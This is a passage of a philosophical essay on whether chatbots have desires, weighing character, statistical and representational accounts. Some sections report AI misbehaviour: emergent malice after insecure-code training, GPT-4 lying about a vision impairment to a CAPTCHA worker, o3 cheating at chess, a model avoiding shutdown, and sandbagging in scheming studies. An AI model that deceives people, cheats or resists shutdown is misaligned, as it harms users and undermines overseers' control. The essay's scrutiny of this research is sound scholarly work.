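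They also consider Wilson, the volleyball with a painted face that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Wilson's supposed wishes add nothing to a physical account of where the ball rolls. If Chuck's brother joined him and the two men separately predicted Wilson's behaviour from its psychology, we would have no reason to expect their predictions to agree. By contrast, two users who guess whether a chatbot will refuse a request can each check the answer and correct their idea of the character.

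The same conclusion would apply to the assistant as to the Queen if the model behind it had a mind like Roberta's. Keeling and Street deny that it does, because several models or copies may contribute to one conversation, and because a model's output outside the chat format often resembles ordinary predicted text. They also exclude very thin characters. A chatbot told only "You are a pirate" will produce pirate clichés, but the instruction explains these well enough without assuming a pirate's mind.

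Mallory agrees with Keeling and Street that the character is distinct from the software. They disagree over whether a pattern that is useful for prediction is enough to make a want real. Italy has the outline of a boot, and people can use that outline to find Crotone, but Italy is not a boot. A fictionalist like Mallory can likewise say that the assistant's jokes fit the pattern of a wish to amuse, although nobody has that wish. An interpretivist will answer that a wish, unlike a boot, is nothing more than such a pattern. Observing more of the assistant's jokes would not settle this, since both sides expect the same jokes. Evidence of suitable intentions inside a system might change Mallory's mind, because Mallory applied fictionalism only to the chatbots of 2023 and allowed that it might not apply to later systems.

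### Anthropic's persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the character view into a theory of what training does. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit the underlying idea to earlier writers. They claim that a model learns to simulate many characters in the first phase of training, and that the second phase refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. In their view, the Assistant's traits, including its sense of humour, preferences and goals, then largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

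Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. When training reinforces an answer, the model shifts towards the sort of character who would give it. The process resembles the calculation about the joker and the technician, except that the result is stored in the weights and carries over to every later conversation.

The view that the wants belong to a character would explain an otherwise strange result. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and it began to express desires to harm people and take over the world. The code contained nothing about either, but someone who plants security holes without saying so is more likely than most people to be malicious. When the requests openly asked for insecure code, training a model on the same code did not produce the wider malice. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to a child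 praised for bullying and a child praised for playing a bully in the school play.

The persona selection model explains why the first model went on to talk about world domination. A sceptic could argue that the open requests taught the second model to write bad code only when asked, but that explains just the second result.

Marks and colleagues also wrote the opening of a passage of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a familiar goal of AI in stories about machines taking over. The researchers consider it extremely implausible that Claude's training encouraged a desire for paperclips. A model's statement that it wants something may therefore be only the continuation that best fits the story so far. They also cite evidence from inside models, which reuse some of the same representations for the Assistant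 and for characters in stories.

Some behaviour fits no obvious character. For example, models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, which is an odd mistake for a knowledgeable assistant. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the limits of the network, much as a novelist who is bad at physics will write a physicist who makes mistakes. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but the theory becomes hard to refute if its supporters can explain every strange output by saying that the network played its character badly.

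This view leaves open whether there are goals outside the character. One possibility is that the network is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask, which people in the field call a "shoggoth" after a fictional monster. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. An intermediate possibility is that the network contains a simple "router" that switches between characters. A model trained to keep users engaged could learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if no character cared about it.

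A coin-toss test suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes as the user. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to toss a coin and set one of two tasks depending on the result. One was a task the Assistant likes, such as a puzzle about dice, and the other was a harmful task it dislikes. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the *user's* words. In one case where heads meant the dice puzzle, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The effect appeared in many of the 50 versions tested. Before its second phase of training, the same model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

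The network may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, or it may have learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. A third possibility is that the Assistant's traits carry over into whatever the model writes. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence is enough to decide between these explanations. The result poses a problem for Keeling and Street, who cite the same paper for the claim that the model has no coherent psychology apart from the Assistant.

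### Which thing has the want

The want to amuse the user could belong to at least four things: the weights, a running instance (a copy of the model at work on particular machines), the conversation thread (the successive runs that pass along the same conversation), or the character.

Chalmers argues that the partner in a conversation with a language model is a virtual entity tied to the thread. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains his reasoning with an online shopping cart. Machines around the world maintain the cart and none of them is the cart, yet it is a real, lasting object that a customer can put things into. Different machines may likewise handle successive messages in a chat, so there may be no single instance running throughout. But each run receives the conversation so far, and if the character stays consistent enough, the thread can count as one lasting conversation partner.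 Chalmers also draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, in which an office worker's body supports separate streams of memory for work and home, much as one set of weights supports many threads.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that a transcript is not enough to make one continuing person. A patient who sees a new doctor at every appointment does not have the same doctor each time just because the notes are thorough. The essay replies that a new doctor brings a different brain and a different past, whereas the next run of a model can have identical weights and receives the whole conversation. This reply works when the copies are identical. If the company sends a hard question to a larger model, defenders of the thread view have to say how similar the two models must be for the thread to continue.

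The candidates differ on whether the thing that wanted to amuse the user is still there after each of the following changes.

| Candidate | The user opens a new conversation | The user turns the assistant into a villain | The company switches to another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Running instance | Probably not | Only if the same copy replies | No |
| Thread | No | Yes, with different wants | Yes, if the models are alike enough |
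| Character | Yes, if this means the assistant the company designed | No | Yes, if the new model plays the part well enough |

"Character" is ambiguous in the first column. Mallory says that Siri has stayed the same character through many changes of software, which suggests that one character can appear in millions of conversations. Keeling and Street hold that a character's mind exists only once a particular conversation brings it out. They also suggest that a sudden change into a villain replaces one character with another, but that gradual drift does not necessarily do so. Simon, a commenter on pauldfr's Substack, suspects that people talk of personas because they are looking for one set of desires for the whole model. He would assign desires to separate agents, roughly one per conversation.

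What a character identifies with can affect what the system playing it does. Shanahan and colleagues ask what a chatbot would try to save if it were playing a character that feared for its survival. The character might try to protect the servers, the process that serves all current users, or only the instance talking to one user. It might also try to save the state of that conversation for someone to restore later. A character that identified with the servers would have reason to resist their shutdown, while one that identified with a saved conversation might accept the shutdown if the user kept a copy.

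### When a played threat does harm

A character's behaviour can still do harm. If a chatbot can send email or move money, a threat it makes in character reaches a real person, and Shanahan and colleagues note that a victim of fraud would take little comfort in learning that the thief was only playing a role. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) writes that "Real emails are sent" when an assistant makes plans and carries them out with such tools, and concedes that little then separates role play from the real thing.

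Shanahan nevertheless denies that such an assistant has any desires of its own, even a desire to help. It has no body, personal history or autobiographical memory, and so no self worth preserving. These are good reasons to doubt that it wants to survive, but weaker reasons to doubt that it wants to book a flight, at least on the action-based account of desire.

Calling a threat role play may still help people stop it. If the conversation drew the chatbot into the part of a jealous lover, starting a new conversation should remove the threat. If the threat comes from a goal that training built into the weights, it may return in the next conversation, whoever the user is. Someone who sees only the threatening message cannot tell which cause produced it.

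### An actor with only one part

Companies train their chatbots to present much the same assistant in nearly every conversation, which weakens the comparison with acting. We can tell a human actor from his part because he behaves differently offstage. When the assistant is absent, though, the model does not usually show another personality with its own wishes. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, and it continued the text as if it were part of a programming file. If nobody with other wishes is playing the assistant, calling it "only a part" does not distinguish its wants from anyone else's.

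A model that plays one character most of the time is still not identical to that character, because a prompt may bring out a villain that the company never intended. Marks and colleagues describe a less obvious way in which the model and the character could differ. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The switch would mislead the user every time, but an investigator who looked only for a character that wants to deceive would not find one.

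## The view that training and statistics explain the behaviour

The model that switches from Alice to Bob misleads its users because of what its training rewarded, although neither character wants to mislead anyone. Supporters of the statistical view think this kind of explanation accounts for everything a chatbot appears to want. On this view, the want in the story of the pun came only from the user who described it.

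### Motives in moving shapes

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle, and asked them what happened. As Freire and colleagues recount, the viewers saw a social scene with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape, rather than just changes of position. In later experiments, simple patterns of motion were enough to give people the impression of something alive pursuing a goal.

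Justin Barrett, who studies the psychology of religion, has suggested that people detect agents so readily because natural selection would have favoured those who saw too many agents over those who saw too few. Mistaking a bush moving in the wind for a predator does little harm, but mistaking a predator for the wind may be fatal.

Heider and Simmel's film shows that people can have a vivid impression of motive when the thing they are watching has none. The impression is therefore weak evidence of motive, but not worthless, since the same viewers would also see pursuit in a film of a dog chasing a cat. The viewers' story also had some basis, because Heider and Simmel had planned the movements. A chatbot's joke could similarly reflect the intentions of the people who wrote its training text.

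The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to somebody soon fades with ELIZA but lasts with a modern chatbot. Freire and colleagues answer that a chatbot's accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. But if better performance never counts as evidence that a system wants something, critics have to explain what would.

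Programmers can mislead themselves with the names they give parts of a program, before the program has done anything. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces a 1976 passage in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about researchers who use names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". A researcher who calls the main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show. McDermott said he should call it "G0034" instead, and then see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

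Suppose an engineer finds a pattern of activations that is strong whenever the assistant jokes, and labels it "desire to amuse". Renaming it G0034 makes it clear that the engineer has only found a pattern that accompanies jokes. To justify the mental label, the engineer would still have to show that the pattern depends on what the user finds funny and affects what the assistant writes. McDermott's advice allows the label once this has been shown.

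### Parrots and flocks

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell gave the statistical view its best-known image in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They describe a language model as a system that strings together pieces of language from its training text according to how probable the combinations are, without reference to meaning. People talk with intentions, knowledge of the world and some idea of what the other person is thinking. Bender and her co-authors argue that a model has none of these, and that its text seems coherent because readers are used to looking for a speaker's meaning. If they are right, the assistant cannot have been trying to amuse the user, because that takes some idea of what the user will find funny.

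Bender had made a related argument with Alexander Koller in 2020. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that listens in on messages between two stranded people, learns to predict what they will say, and eventually impersonates one of them. The octopus can chat plausibly, but it fails when a good answer requires connecting words to circumstances it has never observed.

According to Freire and colleagues, people sometimes misread the parrot image as a claim that models have no capacities or learned structure at all. The narrower claim is that training on text does not give a model the relation to the world and to other speakers that people have. Even so, there is evidence against the claim that a model's text rests on no model of the world. Li and colleagues trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and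 altering that representation changed the network's behaviour. Learning to predict can therefore produce a model of something, but an Othello board is far simpler than a user's sense of humour, and keeping track of a board is closer to having a belief than to having a desire.

Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, so a model no longer just continues text the way people would. In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, a Cybernetic Forests essay prompted by the 2026 quarrel over "rogue" agents, Eryk Salvaggio says that models still parrot, but that developers have changed what they parrot. In one common method, engineers give a model questions with checkable answers, such as mathematical problems, and reward wording that reliably leads to correct answers. Words like "perhaps" become more likely because they leave many continuations open, whereas "nope" closes them off. Salvaggio compares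 the result to a game of capture the flag that the model keeps playing when there is no flag. For example, when asked whether to visit the barber today or tomorrow, it uses language shaped by training on mathematics.

He calls a group of such agents a "stochastic flock". A thousand agents may be one model run a thousand times, so their agreement isn't the agreement of a thousand independent minds. Using more agents may give more chances to catch a mistake, or all of them may make the same one.

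Salvaggio's account is more plausible for recent models than the original parrot image, but it also leaves more room for attributing goals to them. A parrot repeats what it has heard, whereas this training selects wording for what it achieves, and some philosophers would call a system a candidate for having goals for that reason. The barber example suggests a way to tell a verbal habit from the pursuit of an answer. A habit left over from training should persist where it is useless, while a system pursuing an answer should drop methods that don't help.

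### Does a joke need an intention?

The claim that models lack communicative intentions can be made more exact using the philosopher Paul Grice's 1957 account of meaning. Grice proposed that a speaker who means something intends to affect an audience, and intends this to happen partly because the audience recognises that intention. A man who trips over a chair may amuse people without communicating anything. If he tells a joke, he expects them to laugh partly because they see that he is joking.

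Carlos Montemayor argued in 2021 that GPT-3, an early language model, had no communicative intentions because it had no communicative goals or motivations and could not take part in activities with a shared purpose. Tiehen reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. In his view, understanding other minds means understanding what causes people to act, so models cannot understand other minds either, and therefore cannot form the intentions that asserting or promising requires. The argument depends heavily on its first premise, which anyone who thinks a model can learn about causes from text will reject.

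Nuhu Osman Attah replied to such arguments in *Do language models lack communicative intentions?* (2025). He thinks they rest on Grice's demanding picture of what speakers do, which he considers untenable as an account of human competence. He argues that, in a weaker sense, having communicative intentions means having "degrees of freedom within a system of choices", which language models may have. Models would then differ from people mainly in lacking metalinguistic agency, or control over language itself.

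Freire and colleagues object that a wide range of possible outputs may not be enough for an intention. The remark that the assistant "wanted to make me laugh" is meant to explain why it ended with a pun. The fact that it could have ended with "Fixed" or "Happy coding" doesn't explain this, because a system could have many options and still choose among them with no regard for the user.

Other philosophers question whether meaningful language needs these intentions. Strawson (2018), in *Language without communication intention*, argues that a language could flourish in a community whose members had no communication intentions. Perez Leon (2024), in *Do Language Models Communicate?*, responds to the parrot argument by saying that such intentions are often absent or unreliable even where communication occurs. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, suggests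 judging models by theories of what gives words their content rather than theories of what gives mental states theirs. He applies Ruth Millikan's theory, on which words have functions and a model's words can be about things whether or not the model intends anything by them.

If any of these three is right, Hattiangadi and Schoubye cannot infer that a model's words are meaningless from its lack of intentions. But their opponents also cannot infer intentions from meaningful words, because the assistant's line can be a real pun that uses both meanings of "Python" and still be no evidence that anybody intended one.

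*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes behaviour that looks more intentional. During safety tests, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. In a monologue that the testers had prompted, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The action matched the plan, as one would expect if the model had formed an intention to deceive.

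### What went wrong with the talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) adds facts that retellings of this episode usually omit. A researcher had suggested using the freelance site and also did the browsing, which the model could not do. Without access to the prompts, nobody outside the project can tell how much encouragement the model received.

Summerfield and colleagues compare research into "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a system's developers do not share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". People took this as a new compound word, but she might have signed "water" because there was water and then "bird" because there was a bird. Without a record of all her less impressive combinations, nobody could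 say how often a good one would turn up by chance.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace was at first enthusiastic about his chimpanzee Nim's signing. But when he studied videos of Nim with his trainers, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Early in the twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans had similarly seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, but was responding to cues its trainer did not know he was giving. In Nim's most famous "sentence", which was 16 signs long, he repeatedly asked for an orange. Terrace asked whether apes had simply learned that a flurry of signs would bring food sooner.

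Terrace explained Nim's signing without attributing grammar to him, but the explanation depends on Nim wanting the orange. A sceptical account of one mental capacity may rely on another, so evidence that a system lacks language or reasoning is not automatically evidence that it lacks wants.

Summerfield and colleagues find that studies of scheming share four weaknesses with the ape research: reliance on anecdote, missing control conditions, unclear theory and mentalistic descriptions that the results do not support. For example, researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, found that it did so, and warned that models might hide their abilities. The result is equally consistent with a model following instructions. A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as "hacks" because they might be meant to confuse the opponent, though they might also just be bad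 moves. Summerfield and colleagues do accept that OpenAI's o3 cheated, as it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games.

Some results may seem sinister only because of the scenario used in the test. In one experiment, a model told both to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down sometimes avoided the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such tests with a harmless conflict, for example by telling the model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model wavers in the same way, the first result is evidence of how it handles conflicting instructions, not of a wish to survive.

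They also object to the claim that models "know when they are being evaluated", which was based on a test of whether models could tell transcripts of evaluations from ordinary conversations. A model could pass that test without knowing whether it is being evaluated itself, just as a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

Summerfield and colleagues, writing about the studies available in 2025, do not deny that AI systems might scheme. They are right to demand better experiments, but explaining behaviour as instruction-following does not always rule out a desire, because an interpretivist can ascribe a desire to follow the prompt. A good control condition can show which desire, if any, fits the behaviour.

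The pun needs the same treatment. A single pun is an anecdote, and if the user opened with a joke, that may have cued the pun, as Nim's trainers cued his signs. A researcher could test the assistant on people who have made it clear that they dislike puns. Suppose an assistant that puns from habit would still pun in half of these conversations, while one that wants to amuse would pun in one out of twenty. A conversation without a pun is then 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9, times as likely if the assistant wants to amuse as if it puns from habit. Five in a row are 1.9⁵, or about 25, times as likely.

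### Morgan's canon and the opposite bias

Summerfield and colleagues appeal to parsimony, the principle that researchers should not credit a system with complex cognition if a simpler explanation is available. The classic version in animal psychology is Morgan's canon. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan wrote that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. He had watched his terrier learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog hit on the movement by accident and gradually became quicker, but a visitor who saw only the result might have thought it understood latches.

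Morgan's canon ranks explanations by the faculty they involve, and the lowest faculty does not always give the simplest explanation. A mechanical description of AlphaGo's network involves no faculty higher than habit, but it is far longer than "it wants to win at Go". It is also unclear how to rank faculties in a language model, which can write a sonnet but may fail at a task that a child finds easy. Morgan later added that his rule allowed an explanation involving a higher faculty if there was independent evidence that the animal had it.

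Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that sceptics can be biased too. They call this bias anthropocentric because it involves judging machines by human standards alone. One form is to treat a failure as proof that a system lacks an ability, when something incidental to the ability caused the failure. For example, a model may answer badly when asked whether a sentence is grammatical, even though it consistently gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. The other form is to dismiss a success because the system achieved it differently from how a human would.

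Both mistakes are possible with the pun. The assistant might explain its own joke badly and still be good at suiting jokes to people. It might also do this by a process that no comedian uses, which would not show that it lacked the aim. But accusing a sceptic of bias is not evidence of an aim, and a sceptic who asks for that evidence isn't being anthropocentric. Millière (2026) traces the dispute over whether models have "human-like capacities" or do "shallow pattern matching" to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are. If so, people could agree about everything a model does and still disagree about which description is right.

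### Libraries that invent names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a "cultural technology" that, like a library or a printing press, passes on what people have written. This gives sceptics a more developed alternative to the parrot comparison. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald develop her idea into a view in which models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and any meaning in their text comes from people.

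Lederman and Mahowald first defend the view against an objection. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because somebody wrote the original, but a language model produces sentences that nobody has written before. They reply that each word can inherit its meaning from the training text, while the sentence as a whole inherits its intelligibility from the intelligible sentences there. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. A program that picked single words at random might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but the result would mean no more than marks blown into sand by the wind. By this reasoning, the library view can accept that the line about the tail is both new and meaningful, because its words and its image were already in use.

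A new name is harder to explain by training and statistics. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died after an arrest during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If nobody in the training text had used the name for him, as the task required, the reference cannot have come from that text. On a standard theory, a new name refers to someone because the person who introduces it intends it to. If the model had no intentions, someone else's must explain the reference.

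Lederman and Mahowald consider whose intentions could make a name in a model's output refer to someone. The people who rated the model's answers are poor candidates, because models trained without such ratings can probably do the task too. The developers may have intended the output to be meaningful, as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature. But a team might build an identical model only to measure the probability of sentences, and it would be odd if the same words then referred to nobody. The reference could instead come from how readers understand the name, but a simple theory of that kind would also give meaning to the marks in the sand.

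The remaining possible source of the name's reference is the user who wrote the prompt, and here the library view seems stronger than Lederman and Mahowald allow. Parents could agree to give their baby whichever name they draw from a hat. The name would then refer to the baby, even though the hat has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald answer that GPT-4's name for Robespierre would still refer to him if a random process had generated the prompt. A defender of the library view can deny this, since few people have firm intuitions about such a case. The hat case does differ from GPT-4's in that the parents had already settled which baby they were naming, whereas the user left the choice of historical figure to GPT-4.

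Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that new names are some evidence for intentions in language models, and they find the alternative view that the names do not refer attractive. Even if the names do refer, an intention to use a name for Robespierre is very different from a desire to amuse anyone.

### "It only predicts text"

Many people argue that a language model has no goals because it only predicts text. This conclusion follows only with the further premise that a system that predicts text cannot also have goals.

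The Game of Life counts against that premise, because gliders cross the grid even though the computer only switches cells on and off. Lederman and Mahowald, who agree that language models are fundamentally statistical predictors, make the same point using the example of a model that has read that Lu is a professor of French history. The model's weights explain why it adds that Lu holds office hours and reads French, but we can predict this with far less work by saying that it believes Lu is a French history professor. If "only" means that no such further description is true, the argument assumes its conclusion.

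"Predicts" is also ambiguous. It describes the task on which developers first train a network but doesn't explain how the network does it. A network predicting moves in records of chess games may do better if it infers what each player is trying to achieve. After reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities are no longer simply estimates of how existing text continues. Salvaggio is right that the model still produces one token at a time, but a person typing also produces one letter at a time.

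None of this shows that a language model has goals. A weather model makes predictions too, and it has no goals. Sceptics can also accept that the two descriptions are compatible and argue that, once training has explained the pun, there is no need to posit a desire as well. This is a better argument, but it confuses how a tendency arose with what the tendency is. People still like sugar even though evolution explains why they do. Training might likewise have produced a desire to amuse, so the question is whether the model has that desire or only a habit of punning.

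"It learned that from its training" fits almost anything the assistant might do. If the assistant stopped punning for people who dislike puns, a sceptic could say that it had learned tact from tactful writers. To make a testable claim, sceptics have to name the text or reward responsible and say where the behaviour should appear. Developers could do this once they had traced a model's fondness for creature metaphors to a reward. Similarly, if ratings gave the assistant a mere habit of joking after successful repairs, it should also joke in repair logs that it has been told only another program will read.

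## The view that a desire is a state inside the system

Representationalists hold that a desire is a state inside the system that represents an outcome and, together with beliefs, causes action towards it. On this view, the assistant wanted to make the user laugh if a state inside it represented the user's amusement and, together with a belief that a snake joke would amuse this user, caused it to produce the line about the tail. Training on ratings might have given the assistant this desire or only a habit of joking. Representationalists regard these as different arrangements inside the network, and which one the assistant has as a question of fact.

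In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1987 version of the view. Fodor required the states to have causal powers and to be about something, so that they can match the world or fail to. He also required everyday generalisations about belief and desire to be largely true of them. One such generalisation is that people who want tea and think there is some in the kitchen tend to go there.

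When a belief and a desire represent the same thing, only their causal roles distinguish them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of a system that represents members of some group as often being denied loans. The system may have noticed an injustice if this representation is a belief, but it will try to bring the injustice about if the representation is a goal.

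On this view, successful prediction is evidence of a desire but doesn't guarantee that there is one. Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a list, is as predictable as a witty person. A representationalist can still say that it wants nothing, because none of its states represents anybody's amusement.

### What it takes to represent something

Goldstein and Levinstein, who published the final version of their paper in July 2026, ask whether language models satisfy the main philosophical theories of representation. Their central example is the network that learned to predict legal Othello moves from lists of moves alone.

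On informational theories, a state represents something only if it carries information about it, as smoke does about fire. Fred Dretske defined this strictly. A state *s* carries the information that *p* if, given suitable background conditions,

P(*p*, given *s*) = 1

Other philosophers require only that *s* make *p* more probable. Researchers test for information with a probe, a small separate program trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. In the Othello case, the probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and were wrong 1.7% of the time.

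A probe could recover the board from the network's activations even if the network had no representation of the board. The activations might preserve the list of moves, and a probe that had learned the rules of Othello could work out the board from that list. So Fodor and others add a causal test, which requires the network itself to use the state. The Othello network passes this test, since editing its representation of the board changed its moves. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a similar test for grammar. After "I ate these", a model should favour "apples" over "apple". If editing its representation of "these" from plural to singular reverses that preference, the model was using the representation.

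Goldstein and Levinstein treat Fodor's requirement about everyday reasoning as a further test. An Othello game can open with any of four moves, and the researchers removed all games starting with one particular move from the training data. The network did equally well on those games. However, later work suggests that the network chooses moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this may make its behaviour less like psychology.

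Structural theories require the relations among a system's states to mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this with GPT-3, which had learned from text alone. Given the numerical codes for a few shades of red, it could match codes to the names of blues. Because it might have memorised such codes, they also tested it on systematically altered versions of the colour scale. But structure alone cannot determine what a state represents, since the same branching diagram could show a family or a river and its tributaries.

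On teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its function, and its function depends on why evolution or some similar process selected it. Toads, for example, have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, which was selected because it helped them catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects weights in a comparable way, by keeping the changes that reduce errors. They don't think it matters to the theory that mutations are random while gradient descent is not.

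It is harder to say what training selected a state *for*. Karen Neander takes the toad's state to represent small, dark, moving things, although eating flies kept the toads alive. It is similarly unclear whether a state behind the assistant's jokes would represent the user's amusement or a rater's approval.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. They accept that representation comes in degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions for it to a small degree. But nearly all their evidence concerns how models represent the way things *are*. A program that marks the funny lines in radio scripts might, because of its training, carry and use information about what amuses an audience without wanting anybody to laugh.

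### Whether anything steady drives the behaviour

To have desires, a system must also be disposed to act on what it represents. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the worry that a chatbot can't do much except write. They reply that some models control robot arms, and that a person who could act only through text might still have beliefs and desires.

Researchers have found some signs of planning in GPT-3 in experiments with bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After playing the responder, GPT-3 tended to offer more when it became the proposer. The change shows that experience in one role affected its choices in the other, but not whether the model was trying to win, be fair or imitate a considerate player.

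The more recent evidence comes from coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. They break a task into parts, test their work and try something else when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is natural to describe this behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, but they mention three complications. The agent gets its goal from a user's instructions, it starts each session with no memory of the last, and its behaviour comes from several sources that may conflict.

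A desire can come from someone else's instruction, as when an employee comes to want a bug fixed because her manager told her to fix it. It can also be brief, like a desire for a sandwich that lasts ten minutes. Conflicting influences are a more serious complication. If an agent's training favours caution, its system prompt favours speed and its user favours thoroughness, there may be no single state that organises what it does.

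Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires may be that models' behaviour is unstable from prompt to prompt. One possible response is that every session produces a new agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Another is that a model has one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things in different sessions because it does not always say what it believes.

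That second response needs independent support. Almost any inconsistency would fit a hidden wish to please, so inconsistency cannot be the evidence for one. Representationalists can also look for evidence in the model's internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that researchers have complete access to these states, which nobody has for a human brain, and they expect this to make the question easier for representationalists than for interpretivists. But researchers can have every number in a model without knowing what the numbers represent. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models do have robust internal representations, but that the evidence on beliefs and desires is inconclusive.

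### Desires that nobody feels

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach a more confident conclusion about "language agents", programs that combine a language model with stored memories and goals. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are language agents. The program records what each character observes, gives the most important memories to the model and prompts it to plan the character's day. One character's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. That character invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in the plans.

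The sentence recording this goal meets Fodor's conditions directly. It is about a party, it affects what the character does, and it combines with the character's stored observations much as a desire combines with beliefs. Anyone can open the file and read it. But a language model has to interpret the sentence before it can affect what the character does, so part of what makes it work as a goal is in the network, where nobody can read it directly.

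None of this requires the character to feel anything. *AI Wellbeing* uses two imagined cases to support the idea that desires don't require feelings. In one, an agent acts purely out of duty and takes no pleasure in it. In the other, aliens make contact, and we can plausibly know they have beliefs and desires before we have any idea whether they are conscious.

The first case separates desire from pleasure, but the dutiful agent might still be conscious, as dutiful people are. The case of the aliens is more relevant because it suggests that we ascribe desires by looking at what creatures do and how they are organised, without checking for experience. An opponent can reply that we would be assuming the aliens were conscious, and would withdraw the ascription if we discovered that they felt nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also quote the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, who writes that on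 the standard theory a desire is a desire whether or not it is part of consciousness. Schroeder himself rejects that theory, so the quotation shows what the theory implies but gives no further reason to believe it.

The opposing view is that a state that could never be felt is not a desire. This follows from the hedonic theory, which holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. The theory allows for standing desires, since a sleeping person can have such a disposition, but it rules out desires in a system that can never feel pleasure. One attraction of the theory is that it explains how people find out what they want. Someone choosing between two jobs may imagine each and notice which is more pleasant to think about.

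Warren Quinn's example of a man compelled to turn on radios gives the hedonic theory some support. Whenever the man sees a radio that is off, he is disposed to turn it on, though he doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good in doing it. Many people feel that he does not, in the ordinary sense, want the radios on. A supporter of the hedonic theory can explain this by saying that the prospect gives him no pleasure.

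Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest an explanation that does not mention feeling, in which people are genuinely attracted to an action when they reach it by reasoning from their basic goals. This rules out addiction and rote habit. By this standard, an assistant that puns by reflex has no genuine desire to pun, but one that works out what will amuse the user might have a desire to amuse.

However, the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who works on agency in AI, argued in 2024 that the Smallville characters probably lack desires, though they are agents with goals, according to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* In his view, desires must feed into practical reasoning, and a creature must acquire and revise them through processes that tend to make them fit together. For example, people drop a plan that keeps frustrating them or lose interest in a hobby. The Smallville characters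 reflect on their memories, but their designers fixed their goals.

Butlin's second condition may describe typical human desires rather than a requirement for all desires. If someone woke up with a strong and lasting wish to see Iceland, unrelated to her other interests, she would still want to see Iceland. The condition is more convincing as an account of when a desire matters to its owner. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, makes a related proposal that complex desires must be built from simpler ones. If so, AlphaGo would not really care about winning at Go, because it seems to lack such simpler desires.

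### Three theories and one video game

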